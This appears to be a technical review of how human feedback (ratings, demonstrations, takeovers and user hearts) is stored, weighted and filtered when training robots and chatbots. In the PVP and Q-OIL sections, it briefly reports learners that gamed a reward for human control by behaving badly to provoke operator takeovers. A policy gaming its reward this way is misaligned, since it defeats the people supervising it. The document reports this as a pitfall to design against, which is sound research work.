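In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found repeated items in existing data on chatbots. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues think such ratings often reflect no real opinion, so averaging them would produce a number that looks precise but means very little.

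Removing inconsistent raters can also shift the result in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found that, in a dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent raters scored prompts about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale than the less consistent ones. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The filtered verdicts may be better, but the researchers did not test whether training on them produces a better reward model. A developer who applies such a filter should check whose views it removes and how the results change.

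Consistency also doesn't show that raters are answering the same question. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every repeat test, and so will someone who always takes it to mean "comforting", but the two will disagree with each other. Rewriting the instructions would fix this disagreement, which a filter would hide by picking one of them as the reliable rater.

When people want different things, software can train more than one policy. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts users into a few groups and gives each group its own reward model. The software assigns each user to the model that best predicts their good and bad ratings, retrains each model mainly on its own group's ratings, and repeats both steps. It gives ratings from other groups a small weight so that a model with few users doesn't overfit.

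They tested this with 30 scripted users who gave different weights to qualities such as stability and energy use in simulated walking robots. Dividing the users into three or five groups served them better than one shared model or 30 individual models, both on average and among the worst-off 30%. Individual models had too few ratings to learn from, while the shared model mixed conflicting ones. The advantage largely persisted when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the ratings to imitate human mistakes. But no real people took part, and scripted users have stable preferences that fit a formula.

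Grouping suits differences in taste, such as how fast a walking aid should move. It would not suit the disagreement over the cable, because only the five people who noticed it would get a careful robot, and everyone else's would still damage cables. Someone needs to look at the clip and, if the five are right, correct the label for every user.

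## How should feedback be stored so that scarce human data still counts?

Correcting the label on the power-cable clip changes the delivery robot's behavior only if the training code samples that clip often enough. One update moves a neural network's weights slightly, and later updates on other data can undo the change. Learners therefore replay feedback, training on the same stored item many times. A replay takes a moment of computing, whereas a new rating or takeover requires a person's attention.

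### Two early designs

Deep TAMER stores human ratings in a buffer and replays them because people can't supply them as fast as the software can train on them. Warnell and colleagues received about one rating every 25 time steps but updated the reward model from the buffer every 10, so in 100 steps the model had ten updates from stored ratings and about four from new ones. The original TAMER learned from each moment only once.

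Each entry in Deep TAMER's buffer holds a rating and every moment it might refer to. For each batch, the software draws several ratings at random and trains on all the moments attached to them. A new rating also triggers its own update, so it affects the agent immediately. The software keeps every entry, which is practical because a 15-minute session produces only about 1,000 ratings.

*FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) used two buffers to train agents on Atari games. The first held recordings of the agent's play and trained the network that chose its moves. A person viewed some of these recordings and rated actions and situations as good or bad, and the software saved the ratings in the second buffer. The ratings trained a separate feedback network, whose predictions became small bonuses on top of the game's own score. After every 300 new ratings, the software retrained the feedback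 network on the whole second buffer. It left "not sure" answers out of training instead of recording them as ties.

FRESH also stores a mask with each rating, a random list of the network's output heads that should learn from it. It used ten heads for actions and ten for situations, and withheld the bonus where they disagreed too much. Drawing a new mask at every replay would eventually train every head on every rating, making their disagreement a weaker sign of gaps in the data. The agent averaged 187 points in Bowling with ten heads of each kind, about 21% more than a human expert, but scored below the expert with one of each.

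### How human data gets lost in a large buffer

Every item in these two feedback buffers came from a person. Takeovers are harder to protect, because software often stores them among the robot's own steps. The robot also needs less help as it improves, so the human share of the stored steps keeps shrinking. Suppose the training code draws batches of 256 steps at random from everything stored.

| Steps stored | Human steps among them | Human steps in an average batch |
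|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,500 | 38 |
| 50,000 | 1,900 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 5 |

If the software instead keeps the 2,000 human steps in a separate buffer and draws half of each batch from it, every batch contains 128 human steps. Over 1,000 updates, it replays each human step an average of 64 times instead of 2.6, or 25 times as often.

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, report that dilution sometimes kept a driving policy from accelerating at the start of a drive, even though the person had already demonstrated how several times. Pulling away takes only a moment, so it made up a tiny part of the buffer. Their method, PVP, stores human and autonomous steps separately and draws equal numbers of each.

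In the CARLA driving simulator, PVP reached its destination in 73% of test drives, compared with 33% for a version without balanced sampling. However, people supplied only 2,800 steps in the unbalanced version and 6,600 in the full one, so part of the gap may come from having less human data. Peng and colleagues give no spread for the unbalanced result, which suggests they ran it once. Dilution was also milder than in the example above. People drove 6,600 of the full version's 24,000 steps, so a uniform batch would have been 28% human. The experiment supports balanced sampling, but it doesn't measure how much balancing helps when the human share is 2%.

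Keeping only the human steps would be a mistake too. A version of PVP that discarded the agent's own driving also succeeded in just 33% of drives. The agent's steps show what happens after an action, which the software needs to estimate the long-run value of actions no one corrected.

### What the extra replays cost

A learner trained repeatedly on the same human steps can memorise them. At ten steps per second, 2,000 steps are 200 seconds of human control, or perhaps 40 takeovers of five seconds each. Neighbouring steps look almost identical, so the learner has closer to 40 examples than 2,000. If the operator corrected the arm to the left while a lamp was reflected in the table, the learner may learn to move left whenever the reflection appears.

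Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, using RLPD, a method that draws half of each batch from data collected before training. They wanted to run many updates for each new step so that the learner could use the old data quickly, but too many updates cause overfitting. Averaging over a large group of critics (networks that estimate an action's long-run value) worked better than the common remedies of dropout and weight decay. They used ten critics by default instead of the usual two.

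A second danger is that the critics overestimate actions missing from the data. Training moves the value of an action towards

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action the policy would take there, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. If nobody has tried $a'$ in that state, $Q(s', a')$ is a guess. The policy prefers actions with high estimates, so it tends to pick guesses that are too high, and the next update spreads the error to earlier steps. In some runs the estimates grew without limit.

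Ball and colleagues prevented this with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the critic so that the weights in its last layer limit how large its output can get. They tested it on three simulated tasks for a robot hand, using only 22 human demonstrations. RLPD beat earlier methods that had used the full set of 500 recordings, but the hand made no progress on any task without layer normalisation.

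Half is a sensible default for the human share, though results changed little when Ball and colleagues varied the proportion. Drawing a quarter from the old data slightly improved the final result on one walking task, but made learning slower and less consistent where rewards were rare. A fixed split also keeps the learner's new experience from being diluted when the old data is the larger source. When Ball and colleagues put a large set of mediocre recordings into a single buffer, the learner improved quickly at first and then stalled, probably because it rarely drew its own new experience.

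RLPD still treats all steps from one source alike. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) criticises this and selects stored steps by how useful they are to the current policy. *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (Cai, Mao and Lebiere, 2026) ranks steps by how similar they are to the robot's present situation, how common such steps are, and how recently they occurred. Its system keeps one buffer for the learner and another for an automatic safety controller that takes over in place of a person, and trains on the top-ranked steps from each. But the steps most similar to the present are often near-copies of one another, so selecting them could make memorisation worse.

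### Two buffers on a real robot

HIL-SERL, the training system that UniIntervene started from, applies RLPD's equal sampling to physical robots. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how HIL-SERL stores its data.

| Data | Demo buffer | RL buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 30 demonstrations recorded before training | yes | no |
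| Steps during a takeover | yes | yes |
| Steps chosen by the policy | no | yes |

Takeovers go into both buffers because they are human data and also part of what happened during training. The copy in the demo buffer keeps them from being diluted by the robot's own steps.

The system runs as two processes. The actor process controls the robot, lets the operator take over with a SpaceMouse and sends every step to the learner process. The learner process holds both buffers, draws equally from them, updates the policy and periodically sends the new version back. The robot therefore doesn't have to stop for each update. But by the time the learner trains on a step, the policy that produced it may be several versions old, so the training method has to work with off-policy data, meaning data that the current version didn't produce.

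HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test attempts at each task after one to two and a half hours of training on most tasks and six hours on the hardest. The tasks included inserting a memory card and fitting a timing belt with two arms. Policies that imitated people succeeded 49.7% of the time on average, with comparable amounts of human data for most tasks. HIL-SERL's policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds compared with 9.6. A learner can replay human steps in half of every batch and still outperform the human, because it uses those steps to estimate which actions lead to success and doesn't have to copy them.

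Takeovers helped more than extra demonstrations on two of the three tasks where Luo and colleagues compared them. With 200 demonstrations and no takeovers, the robot inserted the memory card in 48% of attempts and never assembled a car dashboard, but it always flipped an object in a pan. Takeovers probably help because they start from the robot's mistakes, which a skilled demonstrator rarely makes. None of these tests changed the sampling ratio or merged the two buffers, so HIL-SERL's success is not direct evidence for its storage design.

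Luo and colleagues also warn operators against repeatedly finishing the task for the robot in long takeovers, especially early in training. The critic then learns that the states just before a takeover lead to success, even though the policy could not have succeeded from them on its own. Storing these takeovers in the demo buffer makes the learner replay the misleading successes often.

The two-buffer pattern is still in use. *BEE* (2026) sends every step to one buffer and copies the operator's corrections to a second. *Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training via Asynchronous Replay-Anchored Policy Improvement* (2026) also draws half of each batch from a demo buffer, but fills that buffer with takeovers and the robot's 20 fastest successful attempts. When the robot succeeds faster, the new attempt replaces a slower one.

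This gives the learner good examples even when takeovers become rare, but it also dilutes the human data again. If the 20 attempts last 100 steps each and the operator has contributed 500 steps, only a fifth of the "demo" half is human data. Speed can also be a poor measure of quality. In *OHP-RL*'s bell-pressing task, a policy trained without the operator's preferences rushed towards the bell and often moved sideways near it, which risks tipping it over. A buffer that favours the fastest successes could preserve that behaviour.

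Other recent systems use a single buffer. *ALOE* (2026) stores all autonomous and human steps together, including failures. *EXPO-FT* (2026) keeps HIL-SERL's separation between acting and learning because its much larger robot model is slow to choose actions and to update.

### Storing the action that the operator replaced

A learner can replay a takeover often and still learn little from it. *GAINS* (2026), which proposes a rival method, found that HIL-SERL's attempts became only slightly shorter during training, and attributes this to HIL-SERL's limited use of the takeovers it replays. HIL-SERL doesn't record the action the policy would have taken when the operator overruled it.

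PVP stores both the operator's action and the policy's rejected action. It trains the critic to value the first at +1 and the second at −1, without using any task reward. It then passes these values back through the other stored steps. With a discount of 0.99, an action that leads to a state worth +1 gets a value of 0.99, and the action before it gets 0.98.

The rejected action needs this special treatment because the robot never carried it out. Nobody knows what would have happened next, so the software can't store it as an ordinary step with a reward and a next state. Peng and colleagues also tried giving a reward of +1 for every step under human control, but the policy learned to drive badly so that the person would take over.

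OHP-RL uses the pair of actions to train the policy directly. When the operator takes over, the software saves the operator's action $a_p$ and the rejected action $a_w$ in a preference buffer, and it draws equally from this buffer and the robot's own experience. For each stored takeover, it asks the current policy for an action $\tilde a$ and adds a loss of

$$\beta(s)\,\big(\lVert \tilde a - a_p \rVert - \lVert \tilde a - a_w \rVert\big).$$

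The loss falls as the policy's action moves closer to the operator's and away from the rejected one. Suppose the policy proposed no movement and the operator moved the arm up by 2 cm. Ignoring the weight $\beta$, staying still gives a loss of 2 − 0 = 2, moving up by 1 cm gives 0, and moving up by 2 cm gives −2, but so does moving up by 5 cm (3 − 5). The policy can therefore learn from the takeover which direction to move, but not where to stop. It has to learn that from the task's reward, which may be why a version of OHP-RL without that reward succeeded in only 34% of attempts at pressing the bell.

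The weight $\beta(s)$ determines how strongly the takeover counts in each state. A stored takeover can go stale, because the policy may have stopped making the mistake that prompted it. The software therefore doesn't use the stored rejected action to set the weight. It asks the current policy for a new action and compares the critic's values for that action and the operator's:

$$\beta_{\text{target}} = \sigma\big(Q(s, a_p) - Q(s, \tilde a_w)\big),$$

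where $\tilde a_w$ is the new action and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the operator's action is worth 0.8 and the policy's is worth 0.3, the target is $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$. Once the policy's action is also worth 0.8, the target falls to 0.5. In states without takeovers, training pushes the weight towards zero.

The takeover therefore keeps half its maximum weight even after the policy has caught up. With a single reward of 1 for success, values usually lie between 0 and 1, so the target rarely falls outside the range 0.27 to 0.73. The software slightly reduces the weight of old takeovers but does not reduce it to zero.

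*OHP-RL* compares its method with several others on a Franka arm. SILRI trains an extra network to imitate takeovers and keeps the policy close to that network. The researchers modified PVP for tasks with rare rewards. The table shows success rates without human help.

| Task | HIL-SERL | Modified PVP | SILRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a ball | 36% | 32% | 46% | 70% |
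| Move a sandbag | 16% | 34% | 66% | 68% |

OHP-RL clearly leads only in pushing the ball. On the sandbag it beat SILRI by just two percentage points, although it is described as substantially better there too. It coped better than SILRI when operators moved the arm to safety instead of towards the goal, falling to 52% while SILRI fell to 30%. This matters because real corrections are often imperfect.

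These results don't show how much the extra field contributes, because no version of OHP-RL left out the rejected action, and the modified PVP, which also learned from comparisons, did much worse on the two harder tasks. The test of the weight is more informative. With a fixed weight of 0.5 in every state, success on the bell task fell from 100% to 76%. When the software trained the weight towards 0.5 in takeover states and towards zero elsewhere, success stayed at 100%, though each attempt took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4. On this task, lowering the weight outside takeover states mattered more than adjusting it as the policy improved.

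The rejected action is still worth storing because it takes little space and the software can't recover it later. In *RL Token* (2026), each record holds the action that the robot carried out and one that a large pretrained model suggested, but during a takeover the operator's action overwrites the rejected suggestion.

### What to record with each item

A record of one takeover step could look like this.

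| Field | Example | What the software can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Situation, action and next situation | Image, "up 2 cm", next image | Learn what the action led to |
| Source | Takeover, operator 7 | Control the human share of a batch and check one person's corrections |
| Rejected action | "Left 3 cm" | Compare the two actions |
| Policy version, episode and time | Version 212, episode 90, 14:03:22 | Find the steps before the takeover and exclude data from old versions |
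| Original feedback | Takeover, no rating | Recalculate the reward when the reward model changes |

Some methods need to store additional fields. The system that keeps its 20 fastest successes uses a policy that turns random noise into an action, and it stores the noise so that later updates can start from the same point. FRESH needs to store its masks for a similar reason.

A source label can replace separate buffers. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, store everything together in a system called Sirius, which imitates the stored actions. They label each step as a demonstration, a takeover, ordinary robot control, or robot control just before a takeover. Each class $c$ then gets the weight

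$$w(c) = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)},$$

where $P(c)$ is its actual share of the data and $P^*(c)$ is the share it should have. Takeovers should make up half, and the 15 steps before each takeover should count for nothing, because the robot was probably already going wrong. Suppose the store holds 10% demonstrations, 5% takeovers, 5% steps before takeovers and 80% ordinary robot steps. Demonstrations keep their share and a weight of 1, takeovers get 0.5/0.05 = 10, and ordinary robot steps get 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

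On two simulated assembly tasks, Sirius succeeded most often when human takeovers made up half of its training samples, and less often when the share was higher or lower. Ball and colleagues found that the proportion mattered less, but their learner could use rewards to judge the stored actions, while Sirius copies them.

Weighting and separate sampling give human data the same average influence, but weighting is noisier when human data is very rare. In the earlier example, a uniform batch would contain about five human steps, each with a weight of 25, so one odd correction could dominate an update. Software can avoid this by using the labels to draw 128 human steps, as if they were in a separate buffer. Labels also let a developer change the split later without rebuilding the store.

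Steps with the same label can still be different kinds of data. After the operator hands back control, the policy chooses the actions, but it may be in a situation that it could never have reached alone. *RaC* (2025) therefore ends the attempt as soon as the takeover ends, so that the robot reaches later stages of the task only through its own actions. But the robot then gets little practice at the later stages until it masters the earlier ones. When operators hand back control late, as Tang and Zhi describe, the extra steps also dilute the correction. A balanced batch can't fix this, because those steps are labelled as human too.

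### When to discard old feedback

Liu and colleagues compared five ways of limiting the store to 500 attempts. The robot had collected more than 3,000 attempts on one task and more than 1,600 on the other. They discarded the oldest attempts first, the newest first, random ones, those with the most human control, or those with the least. Only discarding the attempts with the least human control matched the results of keeping everything. With this rule, the policy also learned twice as fast.

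Discarding data by age failed because useful takeovers happened throughout the robot's deployment. If an operator showed the robot how to free a jammed gear in the first week, that demonstration is just as useful in the tenth, as long as the gear and the robot haven't changed. The comparison covers two simulated tasks with one operator each. The system learned by imitation, and an operator made sure that every attempt eventually succeeded. A system that needs to learn from failures might need a different rule.

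Ratings become outdated faster than demonstrations because people's standards change. A buffer like Deep TAMER's makes this worse, since early ratings are available for more draws. If ratings arrive steadily and the software draws uniformly from all those stored so far, the 10th of 1,000 ratings is replayed about 44 times as often as the 900th. If the trainer becomes stricter during the session, the learner trains mostly on the earlier, more lenient ratings. Drawing a fixed part of each batch from recent ratings would limit this imbalance.

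Ratings of the kind COACH assumes also become outdated as the policy improves, even if the person's standards stay the same. The software can use the stored policy version to exclude outdated ratings, or it can retrain often enough that ratings are still recent when it uses them, as Cursor does with a five-hour training cycle for its AI coding model.

Rewards that the software calculated from feedback, like the simulated walker's, need to be recalculated rather than discarded. This is possible only if the original behaviour is still in the buffer, so when storage allows, excluding old items from training is safer than deleting them.

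## How should a learner use takeovers that come late or are imperfect?

Training code may replay a takeover, including any mistakes in it, dozens of times. Many methods do not correct for these mistakes because they assume operators step in as soon as the robot goes wrong and then act well. HG-DAgger, a 2019 method that most of the studies below use for comparison, trains the policy to imitate everything the operator does during a takeover.

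### When people step in and how well they act

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) checked this assumption in *Q-OIL* using recordings of eight people who were familiar with controlling robots remotely. Each person supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks while it learned through HIL-SERL. The recordings contain about 200,000 steps, roughly 40,000 of them under human control. To score the steps, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task and a value function that estimates how close a situation is to success.

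Before a takeover, the robot had made less progress over the preceding steps than at other times, but its most recent actions were about as good as usual, so single bad actions did not explain when people stepped in. Teegavarapu and colleagues used this finding to build a simulated operator that is more likely to take over when the value has risen by less than a threshold over the last few steps. The best fit was a window of nine steps and a threshold of −0.158, on a scale where success is worth about 1. Because the threshold is negative, the model responds more to setbacks than to a lack of progress. On recordings held back for testing, it identified 61% of the steps where people intervened, compared with 45% for a model based on single bad actions. It also gave many false alarms, since people intervened at only 17.5% of the steps it picked.

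The corrections were often poor. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each action by dividing the steps left to the goal after it by the steps left after the best action, so an action that leaves 60 steps when the best would leave 20 scores 3. The reference policy scores 1 by definition, while full demonstrations averaged 1.91 and takeover actions 3.16. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than it started. The operator's action was better than the robot's own in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

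These scores depend on the reference value function, which may undervalue good strategies that the reference policy never tried. For example, if an arm can grasp an object from either side, an operator who prefers the side the reference policy never used could score poorly. Takeovers also begin in more awkward positions than demonstrations do. Even so, if some operators improve on the robot barely more than half the time, imitating all their actions is risky.

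The old assumption can also distort comparisons between algorithms. HG-DAgger competes well with its rivals when the simulated operator is perfect, but falls behind when the operator is weaker. When four real people supervised the training, six algorithms ranked in the order the progress-based simulation had predicted.

### A bonus for following the operator

Q-OIL, the learning method that Teegavarapu and colleagues propose, gives the learner a small bonus for each step under human control. The bonus encourages the policy to try actions like the operator's without forcing it to copy them. But a critic passes value back to earlier steps, so rewarding human control can teach the policy to provoke takeovers, as Peng and colleagues found. With a discount of 0.99, a 50-step takeover that earns 0.025 per step adds about 1 to the value of the state just before it, as much as success does.

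Teegavarapu and colleagues avoid this with two critics. The task critic learns only from the task's reward. The optimistic critic, which trains the policy, moves its estimates towards

$$r + b + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s', a'),$$

where $b$ is the bonus on a takeover step and zero on any other. The value of the next situation comes from the task critic, which contains no bonuses, so each bonus affects only its own step. In simulation, this version worked with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while a version with a single critic got worse as the bonus grew.

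The bonus matters less as the robot needs less help, because takeovers then make up a smaller share of the randomly drawn batches. This dilution is useful here, although two-buffer designs try to prevent it. The policy also imitates takeovers directly, but with a weight of only 0.1.

On three tasks with a Franka arm, Q-OIL's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of competing methods, with almost 30% less human effort. Training was short and one person supervised all of it, so the results are stronger evidence of faster learning than of better eventual performance. Q-OIL also improved a large pretrained model on a two-armed robot. It put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, while a competing method with the imitation term but no bonus never succeeded. When pouring coffee beans from a test tube, Q-OIL succeeded in seven of ten attempts and the competing method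 in three.

### Learning from what came before a late takeover

Q-OIL makes better use of the operator's actions, but a late takeover doesn't include a correction for the original mistake. Suppose a robot drifts off a path and the operator takes control just before it hits a tree. The recording shows how to steer away from a tree, but it contains no human action at the point where the robot left the path, so a policy that only imitates the operator will drift again.

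*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* measures how much late takeovers hurt learning by training a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger on three equally large sets of takeovers. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones.

The paper's own method, LfDI, treats a takeover as the result of accumulated error. Each action has a hidden cost $c^*(s,a)$, and the operator takes over when the total over a window of $w$ steps exceeds a tolerance $\alpha$:

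$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c^*(s_i, a_i) > \alpha.$$

An attentive operator has a low tolerance for drift and steps in early, after a small one, while a distracted operator has a high tolerance and reacts only when a tree is close.

Nobody can observe the costs, but the tolerances sometimes show which of two stretches was worse. Suppose a distracted operator with a tolerance of 3 takes over after stretch A, and an attentive operator with a tolerance of 1 lets stretch B pass. A's total cost is above 3 and B's is at most 1, so A was worse. Now suppose the attentive operator takes over after stretch C and the distracted one lets stretch D pass. C's total cost is above 1 and D's is at most 3, so either could be worse. The software therefore compares two stretches only if the tolerance during the one that ended in a takeover was at least as high as the tolerance during the other.

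A Bradley-Terry model then learns a cost for each action in each situation, much as it learns rewards from preference pairs. Drifting gets a high cost because it often appears in stretches that end in takeovers, while harmless driving also appears in stretches that don't. To keep the costs realistic, the software adds random errors to the operator's actions and trains the model to predict the size of each error. The policy learns to imitate the operator wherever there are human actions and to choose low-cost actions everywhere, including where the robot left the path.

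Human operators supervised training in three simulated driving tasks. The car failed if it crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Task | Result with HG-DAgger | Result with LfDI | Failures with HG-DAgger | Failures with LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 510 units travelled | 928 units travelled | 85% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 61% completed | 72% completed | 36% | 24% |
| Intersection | 52% completed | 51% completed | 45% | 40% |

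An older method, EIL, also learns from the timing of takeovers but assumes that driving is good whenever the operator doesn't take over. When operators react late, some of that driving is already dangerous, and on the highway EIL drove fastest and failed every time. LfDI led on the highway, where it had more than 2,200 takeovers to learn from. On the humanoid, with only 150 takeovers, LfDI scored 3,863 and a method that learned from direct comparisons scored 3,739, a small gap given how much the results varied.

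LfDI requires the operator's tolerance as an input, so the operator rates each takeover at one of four levels: the robot made a minor mistake, it would have crashed within ten steps, it needed immediate rescue, or it was already too late. These levels describe how bad the situation had become, which is easier to judge afterwards than one's own attentiveness. But someone who noticed the danger late may also misjudge how close it was, and rating 2,200 takeovers is a lot of work. The comparisons also require a tolerance for stretches without a takeover, where there is no event to rate. If the operator was looking away, the absence of a takeover is not evidence that the robot drove well.

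Inaccurate levels make the learner perform worse. In one test, the researchers replaced the reported levels with the ones they had asked operators to aim for. The distance on the highway fell from 928 to 706 and failures rose from 34% to 58%, although this was still better than HG-DAgger.

The researchers had raised these target levels during training because they expected operators to relax as the robot improved. But in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) cite their own earlier finding that people tend to intervene sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when a robot seems more competent. In a simulator, software could avoid some of the guesswork by letting the policy continue from the moment of the takeover and counting the steps until the robot crashes.

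### When to copy the operator

Software can decide from the data when to copy operators, without asking them about their own performance. SiLRI, the method in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025), learns the operator's average action and its spread in each situation. When hanging a decorative Chinese knot on a hook, for example, operators pick up the knot in much the same way each time but vary a lot near the hook. SiLRI keeps the policy close to the operator's average where the spread is small and lets it follow the critic where the spread is large.

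A separate network sets a weight $\lambda(s)$ for each situation. The weight grows while the policy is too far from the operator's average and shrinks once it is close enough. Imitation makes up $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of the training objective and the critic makes up the rest. In a cabinet-opening task, the average weight rose above 1, so imitation outweighed the critic, and later settled at about 0.3, an imitation share of about 23%.

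SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. On the knot task, it reached 100% after an hour, while HG-DAgger fell to 40% as imperfect takeovers accumulated. Zhao and colleagues also had a skilled and an unskilled operator each train a robot to push a T-shaped block. SiLRI held steady at about 74% success, whereas HG-DAgger averaged 63% and varied much more with the operator.

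Consistent operators can still be wrong. If someone always approaches the hook from a bad angle, the spread of their actions is small, so SiLRI enforces that angle. This may be why SiLRI did badly in the OHP-RL study when operators moved the arm to safety instead of towards the goal.

*ROVE* (2026) judges the operator's actions by their results. It trains a humanoid robot with dexterous hands, and operators control the robot through motion capture. An operator who takes over must first match the robot's posture, and often hesitates or pulls a hand back. ROVE separates this adaptation stage from the recovery that follows. It applies a large penalty at the end of adaptation, as if the attempt had failed there. The critic therefore learns low values for the situations before that point and higher values for the recovery, because the recovery leads to success.

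Each step also carries a one-point penalty. For every 16-step stretch, the software calculates an advantage, which is the rise in value minus 16. If the value rises from −100 to −70, the advantage is 30 − 16 = 14. If it rises only to −95, the advantage is 5 − 16 = −11. The software labels the 30% of stretches with the highest advantage as good and the rest as bad. The policy trains on both kinds with their labels, and when the policy acts, the software steers it towards the good kind.

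Over three rounds of takeovers and retraining with ROVE, success rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread in a toaster. HG-DAgger did worse than a policy trained only on demonstrations, and its robot often hesitated as the operators had. ROVE depends on marking the end of adaptation reasonably well. In a version with longer stretches, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover cut success at the whiteboard task from 65% to 50%, a difference of only three attempts in 20.

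*Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (Wang and Wang, 2026) proposes the simplest rule. For each stored situation, the critic compares the stored action with the one the current policy would choose, and the policy imitates whichever has the higher value. If the operator's action is worth 0.8 and the policy's is worth 0.6, the policy moves towards the operator's. Once the policy's own action is worth 0.85, imitation no longer changes the policy. It can then improve in that situation only if the robot tries a better action and stores it.

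Wang and Wang report 99% success at inserting a USB plug after 30 minutes of training, while HIL-SERL took five hours to reach 100%. There are reasons to doubt the size of this lead. Luo and colleagues trained HIL-SERL on most of their own tasks in one to two and a half hours. The success rates of all six methods on the real robot are also identical to those in a simulated peg-insertion task, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Wang and Wang have not yet reported tests that separate the effect of the rule from that of their critic.

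All three methods rely on a critic, which is least accurate early in training, when operators step in most. SiLRI is less affected by the critic's early errors because it relies heavily on imitation at first. Wang and Wang's method averages several critics, which reduces random errors but not errors the critics share.

### What to ask operators to do

Less data needs filtering out if operators know what kind of takeover the learner needs. In *RaC*, operators bring the robot back to a familiar state before correcting the mistake, and end the attempt once the correction is complete.

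If the robot snags a hanger on a shirt collar, for example, the operator first backs the hanger out and then inserts it properly. People rarely record recoveries like backing out. In a sample from DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations, fewer than 4% of the episodes contained one. Yet backing out should be easier to learn than inserting the hanger, because the robot can return to many acceptable positions but has to finish in a very specific one. A robot that can back out can also try again. If each try succeeds half the time and the tries are independent, the robot succeeds within three tries 87.5% of the time.

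The methods above could misclassify such recoveries as mistakes. Backing out undoes visible progress, and a critic that doesn't detect the snag would assign a low value to backing out.

Ending the attempt means the robot reaches later stages only through its own actions, so the data is cleaner because corrections at those stages address problems the robot causes itself. Suppose the operator instead fits the right side of the shirt neatly onto the hanger and hands back control. The robot then starts on the left side from a position it might never have reached alone. If it gets stuck, the operator spends time correcting a problem that may not occur when the robot works by itself.

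In a simulated assembly task, ending attempts this way produced better policies than letting them continue. *RaC* does not test the rule separately on physical robots. With both rules and five hours of data, its robot hung shirts in 78.3% of 60 attempts. An earlier system succeeded in 75% of attempts with about 89 hours of demonstrations, but on a different robot.

Zhao and colleagues instead have the operator complete the first three to five attempts, then let the robot fail even when it goes badly off course. If the robot goes wrong twice in the same place, the operator steps in on the next attempt as soon as the error begins. After five failures in a row, the operator demonstrates the whole task again.

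RaC and SiLRI give different advice because their robots learn differently. RaC's policy only imitates, and its training data leaves out the robot's own steps from attempts that needed help, so letting the robot fail has little benefit. SiLRI's critic needs failures to learn which actions to avoid. The instruction about repeated errors could also help with late takeovers, because the operator knows in advance where the robot is likely to leave the path.

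### The goal, or one way of reaching it?

Suppose a robot is carrying a cup of coffee across a desk, and the operator pushes its arm to the left of a laptop. The operator may want the cup on the left, or may only want to protect the laptop, in which case going right would have been just as good.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, note that a correction may be only an acceptable recovery, better than what the robot was about to do but not what the person wants overall. A learner is therefore safer concluding only that the person prefers the corrected path to the planned one. Using 876 corrections from 120 people, they found that these comparisons were particularly good for inferring the goal. Comparisons between moments before the takeover, which assume that the person's opinion of the robot was falling by the time they stepped in,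 were better for predicting when people would take over.

The timing of a takeover is also of limited use. Wang and colleagues found that it helped software infer the goal early, from the first movement of the correction, but added little information about the task's precise requirements.

Wang and colleagues also describe an earlier method that gives a correction less weight if the robot's current hypotheses explain it poorly. If the robot considers only the distance to the laptop, and the operator pushes the cup away from some papers, the method largely ignores the push. This prevents a false conclusion about the laptop, but the robot still doesn't learn about the papers.

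In the recordings that Teegavarapu and colleagues analysed, the trained policies often chose different actions from the people who had corrected them, although both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. Many of those corrections therefore showed one of several workable routes. Corrections from different people can help separate the route from the goal. If some operators go left of the laptop, others go right and nobody goes over it, the goal is probably to avoid the laptop, and the side is a personal preference. With only one operator, who always goes left, the software would have to ask the operator, or try the right side when the cup is empty and see whether the operator objects.

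## How is feedback from a product's users filtered before training?

Reactions from a chatbot's users need much more filtering than a paid rater's answers, because most users have a task of their own and no interest in training anything. An operator who supervises a robot, by contrast, has agreed to watch it and knows what it is supposed to do.

Users rarely rate the answers they see, whereas paid raters judge every item they are shown. In Meta's AI chatbot, people can press and hold an answer to add a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. The hearts cluster in a few kinds of conversation, such as emotional ones, and often mark a goodbye. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict hearts, counting every answer without one as a negative example, although nearly all good answers lack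 one too. They also raised the share of hearts in the training data to 10%, so the model can still rank answers, but a prediction of 10% corresponds to a real chance of about 0.1%.

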